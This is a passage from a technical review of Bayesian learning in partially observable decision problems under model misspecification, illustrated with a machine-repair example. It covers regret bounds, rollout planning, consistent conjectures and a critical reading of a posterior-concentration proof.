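No algorithm can avoid this in general. Tang and colleagues prove it with a problem that works like a combination lock. The agent must enter one particular sequence of actions, and the observations reveal nothing about it until the last step. With A actions there are A^(H−1) sequences, and once K is at least this large, any learning method has regret of at least √(A^(H−1) K)/20 on some problem of this kind. With two actions and 20 steps there are 524,288 sequences. Even the optimal Bayes-adaptive plan has to try them more or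 less one by one, because it lacks the information to narrow the search.

The exponential factor disappears if the observations always reveal something about the state. The observation probabilities form a matrix with one column per state. The problem is α-weakly revealing if there are at least as many observations as states and the matrix's smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which it can scale a vector's length, is at least α for every candidate. The regret bound is then polynomial in all the quantities involved and proportional to 1/α². For the machine, the smallest singular value is 0.29 if θ = 0.5 and 0.69 if θ = 0.9, so α is 0.29 and 1/α² is about 12. If the candidate set also contained θ = 0.2, α would be zero and the bound would give no guarantee, because under that candidate the alarm is equally likely to sound whether or not the machine is faulty.

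Both algorithms assume a planner that solves the drawn POMDP exactly. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues note that the available solvers are mostly approximate and that this would make regret grow in proportion to T. For their setting, Tang and colleagues show that if the policy in episode k is within εₖ of the optimum for the drawn model, the extra regret is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_K. With a fixed error per episode, this bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but an agent can limit the total by using more computation in later episodes.

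### A sampled conjecture and a short look ahead

Conjectural Online Learning reduces the planning further. The agent plans with each newly drawn conjecture by rollout: it searches ℓ steps ahead in the conjectured model and assumes that a fixed base policy takes over after that. For a single agent, the search chooses the actions that minimise

E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + … + γ^(ℓ−1) c_(ℓ−1) + γ^ℓ J̄(b_ℓ) ]

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of the next steps, and J̄(b_ℓ) is the cost of following the base policy from the belief reached after ℓ steps, as computed under the conjecture. The agent takes the first of these actions, observes the result and starts again. In most of their simulations of network defence, Hammar and colleagues use a base policy much like the machine owner's rule, which resets the servers once the probability of an intrusion reaches 0.75. Their defender also has to guess how far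 ahead the attacker looks, and it learns about this in the same way.

Hammar and colleagues describe the choice of action as certainty equivalence. Like posterior sampling, the method explores by accident, but the agent redraws at every step, so it may abandon an informative sequence of actions halfway through. It also uses the same plug-in belief about the state whatever value of θ it draws. With the fixed 0.6 rule, the draw would therefore not affect whether the machine's owner repairs. The draw affects the choice only when the agent looks ahead, because different values of θ lead to different predictions about later alarms.

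There are two guarantees. The first is that rollout is never worse than the base policy in the conjectured model. If the conjecture is wrong, this says nothing definite about the real system. The second compares rollout with the optimum. It assumes that the conjecture correctly predicts the next ℓ steps, and then

‖J_rollout − J*‖ ≤ [ 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) ] ‖J̄ − J*‖

Here J* is the optimal cost, and the double bars denote the largest difference over all beliefs. The quantity on the right is the base policy's error, the gap between its conjectured cost and the optimal cost.

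Suppose the base policy's error is e. The search uses ℓ − 1 of its steps to improve the estimate of future cost. Each of these steps shrinks the error by a factor of γ, because it makes one more step of cost exact and discounts the rest. The agent then chooses an action using an estimate with error γ^(ℓ−1) e. This can underestimate the cost of the chosen action by γ^ℓ e and overestimate the cost of the best action by the same amount, for a loss of up to 2γ^ℓ e. The agent can repeat the mistake at every later step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2γ^ℓ e/(1 − γ).

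In most of their simulations, Hammar and colleagues set γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, which makes the factor 198. Under the theorem, rollout could then be up to 198 times as far from the optimum as the base policy. The factor falls below 1 only at ℓ = 528, but the computation needed for an exact search grows exponentially with ℓ. With two actions and two observations, there are already about a million possible histories of ten steps, so an exact search of 528 steps is infeasible. Sampling a subset of the histories reduces the computation but adds error. At practical depths, the second bound is therefore useful only if the base policy is already very good, and it is the first guarantee that justifies the method.

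The condition on the conjecture is also hard to meet. After two alarms and another run, the probability of a third alarm is 0.37 if θ = 0.5 and 0.74 if θ = 0.9, so drawing the wrong value violates the condition even at ℓ = 1. A misspecified agent can meet it only if one of its candidates, though false, makes the right short-run predictions.

### One fitted model

An agent can also plan with a single fitted model instead of the posterior. Tan and Xu's algorithm PF-MCTQ does this, refitting the model by maximum likelihood at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent plans under the current fit by searching a tree of depth d, and it tracks its belief about the state with a particle filter. After the two alarms, the agent would choose θ = 0.9, the more likely candidate, and would therefore repair.

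At the bottom of the tree the agent uses an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that the state will be visible from the next step on. It calculates the value of each action in each state under this assumption, then averages these values over the belief. For example, if running a faulty machine costs 1 per step, a repair costs 1.35 and γ is 0.95, repair is the best action under QMDP once the believed probability of a fault reaches 0.60. This threshold is the same for every θ, because an owner who can see the machine's state doesn't need the alarm.

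For the same reason, QMDP assigns no value to finding out the state. Tan and Xu point to problems in which the agent must take extra actions to learn where it is, and shallow planning of this kind never takes them. A deeper tree helps because it includes how observations change later beliefs.

Tan and Xu bound the regret by four terms. They measure the loss at each step as the difference in expected discounted reward from that point on, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for PSRL-POMDP.

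| Source of error | Growth over T steps | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, exploration and the filter's use of the wrong model | T^(3/4) | More data |
| Particle approximation | T / J^(1/(2κ)) | More particles J |
| Random simulation in the search | T / √N | More simulations N |
| QMDP at the bottom of the tree | T γ^(d+1) | A deeper tree |

Only the first term shrinks relative to T as the agent gains experience. The other three add a constant loss per step unless the agent uses more computation. Reducing one of them can increase another. A deeper tree reduces the QMDP error but spreads the simulations over more branches, so for a fixed N the total bound first falls and then rises with d.

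The separation helps a designer see where to spend computing time, but the constants can be very large. For the machine with the costs above, QMDP loses at most 0.49 by having to choose one action for both states. The resulting bound on the planning error is 0.49 γ^(d+1)/(1 − γ), which is 9.4 without a tree and falls below 0.1 only at a depth of 89.

The particle term is worse. The exponent κ depends on the discount factor and on the ratio between the largest and smallest observation probabilities. With θ between 0.5 and 0.9 and γ = 0.95, κ is about 99, and the agent would need more than 10⁵⁹ times as many particles to halve the term. In Tan and Xu's test problem, the error fell slightly faster than 1/√J, so the slow rate probably comes more from the method of proof than from the filter's behaviour.

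The theorem also assumes that the system keeps mixing, meaning that from any state and under any action, the next state has some minimum chance of being drawn from a common distribution. The machine does not satisfy this assumption, because repairing it always leaves it working and running it when faulty always leaves it faulty. Where the assumption holds, the system visits every relevant state by itself, so the agent only has to make sure it tries every action.

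PF-MCTQ does this by acting at random with a small probability. In a stretch of n steps under one fitted model, this probability is η/√n, so the agent takes about η√n random actions. With η of order T^(1/4), the total is of order T^(3/4), which explains the first row of the table. Over a million steps, ignoring slowly growing factors, about 4 per cent of the actions in the last stretch are random. These actions are meant to help the agent learn, but it chooses them without considering how informative they are, so it is as likely to try an uninformative repair as another run.

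The agent in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) alternates between phases in which it only explores and phases in which it follows the best policy for the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It estimates the model with a spectral method, which recovers the hidden probabilities from the joint frequencies of successive observations. This method fails if the actions depend on the history, so the agent can use it only on data from the exploration phases. A Bayesian agent can learn from all its data, because the likelihood of the parameters does not depend on how it chose its actions. But the spectral method lets Xiong and colleagues obtain a regret of order T^(2/3) √(log T) without assuming that a good estimator exists, although they require every transition to have positive probability.

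An agent that always takes the best action under one fitted model does not explore, so it learns about θ only if the actions that look best happen to be informative. Tan and Xu show that acting this way can be enough if the agent starts with records of earlier operation. The first term of their bound then falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T, provided there are at least c²T recorded histories. Here c measures how poorly the recorded policy covers what the optimal policy would encounter, so records from an owner who repaired the machine at every step would not help.

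## What makes a conjecture consistent?

A conjecture is consistent if no other candidate better predicts what the agent observes, given how the agent behaves. A consistent conjecture can still be false. The idea comes from statistics, where the observer's behaviour usually doesn't affect which candidate fits best.

### Best fit for independent data

Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) gives the classical result. Berk dropped the assumption that the true distribution is among the candidates and showed that, as data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. In Esponda and Pouzo's modern version for independent observations, this set contains the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The posterior probability of any candidate with a larger divergence shrinks exponentially,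 at a rate that depends on how much larger the divergence is.

In the earlier example of a fair coin with four wrong candidates, the best fit was 0.6 and the runner-up was 0.3. After 100 tosses, the average log odds correspond to about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6. More tosses make the agent more certain of 0.6, although the coin is fair. The posterior only compares candidates with each other, so a high posterior probability doesn't show that a candidate fits well.

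The best fit need not be unique. If the coin is fair and the candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten heads or ten tails is common, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1. The log odds are a random walk without drift, so whatever its prior, the agent will swing forever between near certainty of 0.25 and near certainty of 0.75. Esponda and Pouzo credit this example to Berk.

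### Averaging over the agent's beliefs

The distribution of an agent's next observation depends on the system's state and the agent's action, and a candidate model may predict well in some situations and badly in others. Any overall measure of fit has to weight these situations by how often they occur.

Different authors choose different weights. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, use the share of time that the agent has spent on each action. For agents who can see the state, Esponda and Pouzo use the long-run frequency of each combination of state and action. When the state is hidden, Hammar and colleagues use the state belief instead. Their occupancy measure ν is the share of time that the agent has spent at each belief:

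νₜ(b) = (number of steps up to t at which the belief was b) / t

Suppose the machine's owner alternates between running and repairing it, and tracks its state under θ = 0.5 when the true θ is 0.7. Half the time, just after a repair, the owner's fault belief is 0. A run then changes the belief to 0.22 if the alarm sounds and 0.06 if it does not. The alarm actually sounds after a quarter of the runs, so ν gives these two beliefs weights of 1/8 and 3/8.

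The discrepancy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the conjectured distribution of the next observation, averaged over ν:

K(θ, ν) = Σ_b ν(b) Σₒ p*(o | b) ln [ p*(o | b) / p_θ(o | b) ]

Here p*(o | b) is the true probability of observation o after the action the policy takes at belief b, and p_θ(o | b) is the corresponding probability under the conjecture. If the policy changes over time, the belief no longer determines the action, so the average must be over belief-action pairs. Under the exact likelihood, each candidate also has its own state belief, so the average must be over all these beliefs jointly.

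The set of consistent conjectures contains every candidate with the smallest discrepancy:

Θ*(ν) = { θ in Θ : K(θ, ν) ≤ K(θ′, ν) for every θ′ in Θ }

A conjecture can be consistent even if it fits poorly, because the definition requires only that no other candidate fit better. Hammar and colleagues give an example in which the defender considers only an alarm that is always right and an alarm that is always wrong. If the real alarm is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, each candidate assigns zero probability to events that happen, so both have an infinite discrepancy and both count as consistent. In practice, Bayes' rule would break down once the data had contradicted both candidates, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

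### How the policy changes the best fit

If the true θ is 0.7 and the only candidates are 0.5 and 0.9, the owner's model is misspecified and the two candidates are equally far from the true value. Which candidate is consistent depends on how often the owner repairs the machine.

If the owner never repairs the machine, it breaks down after ten steps on average and stays faulty. The fault belief then approaches 1 under either candidate, and the owner's observations become, in effect, tosses of a coin with probability 0.7. If the owner alternates between running and repairing the machine, every run starts from a working machine, so the probability of a fault after the run is always 0.1. The table gives the discrepancy per running step in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

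| | Never repair | Run and repair in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fault probability after a run | close to 1 | 0.1 |
| True probability of an alarm | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Probability of an alarm if θ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Probability of an alarm if θ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Discrepancy of 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.00111 |
| Discrepancy of 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.00103 |
| Consistent conjecture | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The repair steps add nothing to the discrepancy. Including them in the average would halve the figures in the last column without changing their order.

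The ranking changes because when two predictions miss the true probability by the same amount, the one nearer to 0 or 1 has the larger divergence. With a faulty machine, θ = 0.9 gives silence a probability of 0.1, although silence occurs 30 per cent of the time. With frequent repairs, θ = 0.5 gives the more extreme prediction, 0.23, compared with 0.27 for θ = 0.9.

The ranking reverses if the owner repairs the machine after every second run instead of after every run. θ = 0.5 then fits better under the exact likelihood, with a discrepancy of 0.00317 per running step against 0.00337 for the other candidate. The better value of θ therefore depends on the repair schedule, and it will keep changing if the owner keeps changing the schedule.

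These figures describe averages, and the posterior may take a very long time to reflect them. For two candidates with equal prior probability, Esponda and colleagues give the approximation

μₜ(θ₁) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp{ −t [K(θ₂, ν) − K(θ₁, ν)] })

The formula replaces the average log-likelihood ratio in the data with its expected value. The error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, but the formula multiplies the average by t, so the error in the log odds grows in proportion to √t. The expected log odds grow in proportion to t and eventually outweigh this error, but how soon depends on the gap between the two discrepancies.

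If the owner never repairs the machine, the gap is 0.071 per step, while the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation has a standard deviation of about 1. After about 200 steps, the accumulated gap equals one standard deviation of the summed ratio, and 0.5 is ahead with a probability of about 84 per cent. After 800 steps the probability is about 98 per cent, so a few hundred steps are usually enough to put 0.5 ahead.

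If the owner alternates between running and repairing, the gap is only 0.000076 per running step, against a standard deviation of 0.093. The accumulated drift takes about 1.5 million running steps to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated total, but the posterior will favour one candidate strongly well before then. Starting from even odds, there is a 75 per cent chance that after 10,000 running steps it puts more than 95 per cent of its weight on one candidate. In nearly half of these cases that candidate is 0.5, which fits worse, so which candidate the posterior favours at this point is mostly due to chance.

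### Consistent, consistent and true

The word "consistent" has two technical meanings here, both distinct from "true". A conjecture is consistent if it is a candidate that fits best for a given ν, and true if it equals the true parameter, whatever the agent has observed. Posterior consistency is a property of the whole learning process. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) defines it for a control problem as the posterior converging, with probability one, to a distribution with all its weight on the true parameter.

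A misspecified agent's posterior can never be consistent in the strict sense, because the prior gives the truth probability zero and updating cannot change that. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) notes this and proves instead that the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a wider sense, a posterior is consistent if it concentrates on the truth when possible, and otherwise on the consistent conjectures.

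Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024), in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*, also distinguish the two ideas. They count a conjecture as consistent if its predictions are closest to the true distribution of observations, however far its parameter is from the true one. For the machine with a true θ of 0.7, the two meanings differ as follows.

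| Candidates | Policy | Consistent conjectures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Never repair | 0.7 | Settles on 0.7, which is true |
| 0.5, 0.9 | Never repair | 0.5 | Settles on 0.5, which is false |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Always repair | All three | Stays at the prior |

In the last row, the true parameter is a consistent conjecture, but the posterior is not consistent in the strict sense, because the owner never receives evidence about θ.

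In everyday use, a conjecture is also called consistent with the data if the data do not contradict it. This requirement is much weaker. Every θ strictly between 0 and 1 meets it whatever the alarm does, because each gives both an alarm and a silence a positive probability.

### When the truth is among the candidates

If the agent is correctly specified and scores the true parameter with the correct state belief, that parameter is consistent under every policy. It gives the true probability of every observation, so each log ratio in the discrepancy is ln 1 = 0. The discrepancy averages these log ratios with weights that depend on the policy, so it is zero under every policy. No other candidate can have a lower discrepancy, because a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative.

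Other candidates also have a discrepancy of zero if they make the same predictions as the truth in every situation the agent encounters, even if their predictions differ elsewhere. Suppose the owner doesn't know the fault rate f either, and again runs and repairs in turn. After a run, the alarm sounds with probability 0.2 + f(θ − 0.2). The true values, f = 0.1 and θ = 0.7, give 0.25, but so do f = 0.2 and θ = 0.45. Both pairs are consistent, and no amount of data from this policy can distinguish them. If the owner ran the machine twice in a row, a second alarm would follow the first with probability 0.38 under the true pair and 0.32 under the other.

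*Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) rules out such ties by assuming that the model is identifiable, meaning that only the true parameter gives the true distribution in all circumstances. The true parameter is then the only minimiser of the paper's weighted divergence. When an agent's actions determine what it encounters, only the circumstances to which ν gives weight matter.

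A related concept in game theory requires an exact match. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), a player's conjecture about the other players is observationally consistent if the player cannot distinguish it from the truth using the feedback from their own action. The truth always meets this standard, but a misspecified agent may have no candidate that does. It can still have one that fits best.

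The guarantee for the true parameter can fail if the agent uses a plug-in belief. Hammar and colleagues define their discrepancy using observation probabilities calculated from the true parameter and whatever state belief the agent holds, so the true parameter has zero discrepancy by definition. But if the agent computed that belief under a wrong model, the observations used to update the posterior will not occur with those probabilities.

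Suppose the true θ is 0.7, the candidates are 0.5 and 0.7, and the owner repairs the machine after every alarm and otherwise keeps it running. The owner tracks the state under θ = 0.5 and so treats silence as weaker evidence of a working machine than it is. After four silent runs, the owner expects the machine to be faulty after the next run with probability 0.23, but the correct probability is 0.16. From this belief, the predicted probability of an alarm is 0.32 under θ = 0.7 and 0.27 under θ = 0.5, while the true probability is 0.28. If p* denotes the actual frequencies, the discrepancy over all running steps is about 0.0018 for θ = 0.7 and 0.0007 for θ = 0.5. The plug-in update therefore moves the posterior towards 0.5, the value that distorted the state belief.

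Li and colleagues describe a similar failure in games. A player predicts the opponent's moves by applying each candidate strategy to the player's own belief about the state, but the opponent acts on a different belief. The player may therefore reject the opponent's actual strategy based on the posterior, even when that strategy is among the candidates.

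## Under which conditions does the posterior concentrate, and why?

The posterior concentrates on the consistent conjectures if the candidates' predictions vary smoothly, the prior covers the whole candidate set, and no candidate rules out anything that can happen. Hammar and colleagues give a proof of this for Conjectural Online Learning, where the state is hidden. Their proof closely follows an earlier one by Esponda and colleagues of a similar theorem for agents who observe the outcome of each action. The newer proof has several gaps, most of which can be filled using the paper's own assumptions. Those assumptions don't fill the gap that arises when the agent's belief about the state is wrong.

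### The theorem

Let K*(ν) be the smallest discrepancy that any candidate achieves for the occupancy measure ν. The excess discrepancy of a candidate is

ΔK(θ, ν) = K(θ, ν) − K*(ν)

It is zero for consistent conjectures and positive for all others. The theorem states that, with probability one,

∫ ΔK(θ, νₜ) μₜ(dθ) → 0 as t → ∞

Here νₜ covers the t beliefs from which the agent predicted its first t observations. The integral is the posterior average of the excess discrepancy. Because the excess is never negative, the posterior probability of candidates whose excess is at least ε is at most 1/ε times this integral. That probability therefore also goes to zero for every ε > 0.

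The theorem has seven assumptions:

1. The candidate set Θ is a compact (closed and bounded) subset of a Euclidean space. The interval from 0.5 to 0.9 with its end points is an example.
2. The prior has full support: it gives positive probability to every open region of Θ.
3. For every observation that can occur at a belief, at least one candidate gives it positive probability.
4. The log-probability ln p_θ(o | b) is Lipschitz in the state belief b. This means that it changes by at most a constant C times the distance between two beliefs, with the same C for every θ and every observation.
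5. For a fixed belief and observation, ln p_θ(o | b) is continuous in θ.
6. At each belief, a single function of the observation, with a finite expected value, bounds the size of the log ratio ln [p*(o | b) / p_θ(o | b)] for all candidates at once.
7. The true parameter vector does not change over time.

The model of Hammar and colleagues has finitely many possible observations, so the sixth assumption requires every candidate to give positive probability to everything that can happen. This makes the third assumption redundant. The third assumption would not be enough by itself, because it holds for the earlier pair of candidates, an alarm that is always right and one that is always wrong.

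### Smoothness in the state belief

The Lipschitz condition applies to the state belief, while continuity is enough for the parameter θ. For example, suppose a faulty machine sounds the alarm with probability 0.5 + 0.4√θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. This function is infinitely steep at θ = 0, so it is not Lipschitz in θ, but it still satisfies the fifth assumption.

The condition on beliefs holds whenever all observation probabilities Z_θ(o | s′) are at least some ε above 0. To see why, write the probability of an observation as an average over the present state:

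p_θ(o | b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s), with r(s) = Σₛ′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) Z_θ(o | s′)

Each r(s) is an average of observation probabilities, so it lies between ε and 1. If turning one belief into another requires moving an amount d of probability between states, p_θ changes by at most d. The logarithm has a slope of at most 1/ε between ε and 1, so ln p_θ changes by at most d/ε. The constant C = 1/ε therefore works for every candidate and observation.

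Hammar and colleagues measure the distance between beliefs with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which depends on both how much probability moves and how far. Their states are numbers of compromised servers, so probability that moves between states travels at least 1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least d, and the same constant works.

For the machine, the distance is the difference between two fault beliefs. If Θ runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the smallest observation probability is 0.1, for silence from a faulty machine under θ = 0.9, so C = 10. The steepest slope that occurs is 6.3, also for θ = 0.9 and silence, when the owner is sure of a fault.

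A lower bound ε also satisfies the third and sixth assumptions. If the true probabilities are at least ε too, every log ratio is at most ln(1/ε) in absolute value. The designer then only has to check that Θ is compact, the prior covers it, the probabilities are continuous in θ, and the true parameters stay fixed.

The Lipschitz condition must hold for each action separately. Hammar and colleagues write the probability of an observation as a function of the belief, without naming the defender's action. If the machine's owner repairs at a fault belief of 0.6, the probability of an alarm under θ = 0.9 drops from 0.65 just below that threshold to 0.2 at it. This jump violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant C. The problem disappears if ν records pairs of beliefs and actions, because the probability is smooth in the belief for each action. With finitely many actions, the rest of the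 proof does not change.

### From Bayes' rule to an average

The proof starts by writing the posterior in terms of the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and a candidate:

Zₜ(θ) = (1/t) Σₖ ln [ p*(oₖ | bₖ₋₁) / p_θ(oₖ | bₖ₋₁) ]

where k runs from 1 to t. Bayes' rule becomes

μₜ(dθ) = e^(−t Zₜ(θ)) μ₀(dθ) / ∫ e^(−t Zₜ(θ′)) μ₀(dθ′)

where μ₀ is the prior. The true probabilities occur in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the agent does not need to know them. The denominator must be positive, which is the purpose of the third assumption, though only the sixth guarantees it.

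Because the exponent contains the factor t, even small differences in Zₜ(θ) eventually determine where the posterior concentrates. The theorem follows if Zₜ(θ) approaches the discrepancy K(θ, νₜ) and enough prior probability lies near the best fit.

### A law of large numbers for dependent observations

The ordinary law of large numbers does not apply to Zₜ, because the observations are neither independent nor identically distributed. The belief changes from step to step, and the agent chooses its actions based on earlier observations. Hammar and colleagues therefore use a version for martingales, which are processes whose expected next change, given the past, is zero.

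Let Xₖ be the log ratio at step k minus its expected value given the history up to that point. Then Xₖ has mean zero given the history, whatever policy the agent follows. The average of the expected values is K(θ, νₜ), provided that the observations at belief b always have the same distribution p*(o | b). This step needs the seventh assumption, since a changing true parameter would change that distribution. We still have to show that the average of the Xₖ goes to zero.

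Consider the weighted sum

X₁ + X₂/2 + X₃/3 + … + Xₜ/t

The terms Xₖ/k are uncorrelated. If each Xₖ has variance at most M, the variance of their sum is at most M(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is less than 1.65M. By the martingale convergence theorem, the sum then converges to a finite value with probability one. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average (X₁ + … + Xₜ)/t goes to zero.

Hammar and colleagues split the log ratio into its two logarithms and bound the variance of each by 1. This bound is wrong because the variance can exceed 1. If one observation has probability 1/2 and nine others share the rest equally, the variance of the log-probability is about 1.21. In their derivation, they drop a denominator between 0 and 1, which makes the expression smaller, although they need an upper bound. They then bound the expected value of ln² p by 1, but with three equally likely observations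 it is (ln 3)², or about 1.21.

The second logarithm, that of the candidate's probability, is harder to handle. Hammar and colleagues omit this half of the proof because they consider it almost identical to the first. But the candidate can give an observation a much smaller probability than its true one. Suppose the machine is always faulty and the true θ is 0.7. For the candidate θ = 0.999, which gives silence a probability of 0.001, the variance of the second logarithm is about 10.

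The error does not affect the theorem, because the argument works with any finite M that applies at every step. If all observation probabilities are at least ε, their logarithms lie between ln ε and 0, so the variance of the logarithms is at most (ln ε)²/4. This is 1.33 for the machine with Θ from 0.5 to 0.9. Without such an ε, the other assumptions still give a bound. The sixth assumption limits the log ratio at one belief, and the fourth limits how much it can change between that belief and any other. Esponda and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the bound on the log ratio has a finite expected square.

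### From one candidate to all candidates

By the law of large numbers, for each candidate θ and any margin η, there is a time after which Zₜ(θ) stays within η of K(θ, νₜ), but this time may depend on θ. If there are finitely many candidates, the longest of these times works for all of them. Hammar and colleagues use this argument in the first part of their theorem, where the defender has a finite list of guesses about how far ahead the attacker looks. In the second part, where Θ may be infinite, they again use a single time for all candidates but do not show that one exists.

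With infinitely many candidates, the waiting times may have no maximum. A very rich candidate set could contain, for every possible run of data, some candidate that predicts that run well. The average for each candidate would still converge, but at every moment some candidate would look much better than it is. Also, each candidate's average converges only outside a set of histories with probability zero, and the union of uncountably many such sets can have positive probability.

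The fourth and fifth assumptions rule this out by making ln p_θ(o | b) jointly continuous in θ and b. The set of pairs (θ, b) is compact, so the function is uniformly continuous on it. For any η > 0 there is then a distance δ > 0 such that two candidates closer than δ have log-probabilities within η of each other, at every belief and for every observation. The common constant C is needed because without it the required δ could shrink to zero as the belief varied.

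One can now pick finitely many candidates such that every θ in Θ lies within δ of one of them. Because the list is finite, there is one waiting time after which Zₜ(θ) is within η of K(θ, νₜ) for every candidate on it. Any other candidate's average Zₜ differs by at most η from that of its nearest neighbour on the list, and so does its discrepancy K, because the terms in p* are the same for both and cancel. After the waiting time, Zₜ(θ) is therefore within 3η of K(θ, νₜ) for all candidates at once. For the machine with Θ from 0.5 to 0.9, a log-probability changes by at most 10 times the change in θ, so 200 evenly spaced values are enough for η = 0.01.

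Esponda and colleagues do prove this step. They also cover Θ with finitely many small balls, but they allow continuous observations, such as a temperature, for which uniform continuity may fail. They therefore use the largest value of the log ratio within each ball. The law of large numbers applies to these finitely many maxima, and the balls are small enough that the expected gap between the largest and smallest values in each is negligible. Since their agent has finitely many actions, the same balls work for every action.

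Their 2019 text mistakenly puts the absolute value signs in this argument inside the sum over time, where positive and negative deviations cannot cancel, so the average would generally approach a positive number. Bounding the average from above with the maxima and from below with the minima, without taking absolute values at each step, fixes the proof.

### How worse candidates lose their weight

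The next step compares bad candidates, whose excess discrepancy is at least some small fixed ε, with good candidates, whose excess is at most ε/2. Candidates with an excess below ε together contribute at most ε to the posterior average of the excess, so only the bad ones can keep that average above ε.

Suppose the agent has passed the common waiting time for a margin η. After one cancels the factor that contains K*(νₜ), the contribution of the bad candidates to the numerator is at most

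ε e^(−t(ε − η))

This uses the fact that x e^(−tx) decreases in x once x is larger than 1/t, so that a candidate with a larger excess contributes less. The good candidates alone make the denominator at least

e^(−t(ε/2 + η)) μ₀(good)

where μ₀(good) is their total prior probability. With η = ε/8, dividing the first expression by the second gives

∫ ΔK(θ, νₜ) μₜ(dθ) ≤ ε + ε e^(−tε/4) / μ₀(good)

The exponential goes to zero, and ε can be as small as one likes. The theorem follows unless μ₀(good) also goes to zero.

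### Prior probability near a moving best fit

For a fixed occupancy measure, μ₀(good) is positive. A consistent conjecture exists because a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum. Candidates near it fit almost as well because the fit is continuous in θ, and a prior with full support gives this neighbourhood positive probability. Without continuity, a uniform prior could give the good set probability zero even if the truth were among the candidates. For example, if θ = 0.7 predicted perfectly but all its neighbours predicted badly, the good set would be a single point.

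However, νₜ changes as the agent acts, and the best fit can change with it, as it did when the machine's owner changed the repair schedule. If Θ is continuous, the set of good candidates could in principle keep shrinking as νₜ changes.

The prior probability of good candidates has a positive lower bound that holds for every νₜ, because the set of all occupancy measures is compact. The distance between two occupancy measures is here how far weight must move across the space of beliefs to turn one into the other. The Lipschitz condition makes K(θ, ν) continuous in ν under this distance, because a small shift of weight to nearby beliefs changes the average log ratio only slightly. Each ν therefore has a small ball of occupancy measures around it for which the same neighbourhood of candidates is good. Finitely many such balls cover all occupancy measures, and the smallest prior probability among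 their neighbourhoods is the lower bound.

Hammar and colleagues treat the expected log ratio as Lipschitz by assumption, but they assume this only of the log-probabilities. The expected log ratio is still Lipschitz, because it is a weighted sum of logarithms over finitely many observations, and both the weights and the logarithms are bounded and Lipschitz.

For the machine, Θ is the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, and changing θ raises the discrepancy by at most 10 times the size of the change, for every repair schedule. All candidates within ε/20 of the best fit are therefore good. A uniform prior gives them a total probability of at least ε/8, even if the best fit is at an end of the interval.

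The proof for finitely many guesses is wrong to state here that one guess has the smallest discrepancy at all times, since this need not be true when νₜ changes. But at each time some guess has the smallest discrepancy, and its prior probability is at least that of the least likely guess, which is already a positive lower bound.

Esponda and colleagues do not need a Lipschitz condition because their agent has finitely many actions. Their discrepancy is a weighted sum with one term per action, so it is automatically continuous in the weights. When the state is hidden, a distribution over a continuum of beliefs replaces this finite list of weights.

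Neither theorem assumes that the agent's behaviour converges. Berk's result is for independent data, and a later extension by Esponda and Pouzo requires the distribution of actions to converge. This is awkward for an agent that acts on its posterior, because its actions may converge only if its posterior does. The newer theorem describes the posterior for any sequence of actions, so Esponda and colleagues can use it to study whether the actions converge.

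### When the state belief is wrong

The law of large numbers for Zₜ also requires a correct state belief, which the assumptions do not include. If the agent uses a plug-in belief from a wrong model, the observations do not occur with the probabilities p*(o | b) in the discrepancy.

One can still say what the posterior concentrates on. Let β be the correct belief, which an observer who knew the true model would hold after the same history, and let b be the belief that the agent actually uses. The next observation has probability p*(o | β), while the agent scores each candidate by p_θ(o | b). If one takes the expected log ratio under p*(o | β), the deviations again have mean zero given the history, so the martingale argument works as before. The posterior then concentrates on the candidates that minimise

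Σ ν(b, β) Σₒ p*(o | β) ln [ p*(o | β) / p_θ(o | b) ]

where ν(b, β) is the share of time spent at each pair of beliefs, and the first sum runs over all pairs. Pairs of beliefs also form a compact set, so the remaining steps carry over under the same smoothness conditions.

Under the corrected theorem, the posterior can concentrate on a false value even when the true value is a candidate and all seven assumptions hold. This will happen to the owner who tracked the machine under θ = 0.5 when the true value was 0.7, because the false value had the smaller corrected discrepancy.

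The same issue arises if the agent rounds its beliefs to save computation. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) combines Bayesian learning with belief quantization, which replaces the continuum of beliefs with a finite set. If an agent scores its candidates only at finitely many beliefs, the Lipschitz condition follows from continuity in θ and a compact Θ. But a rounded belief usually differs from the correct belief, so the corrected discrepancy would determine where the agent's posterior concentrates.

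### What the theorem leaves open

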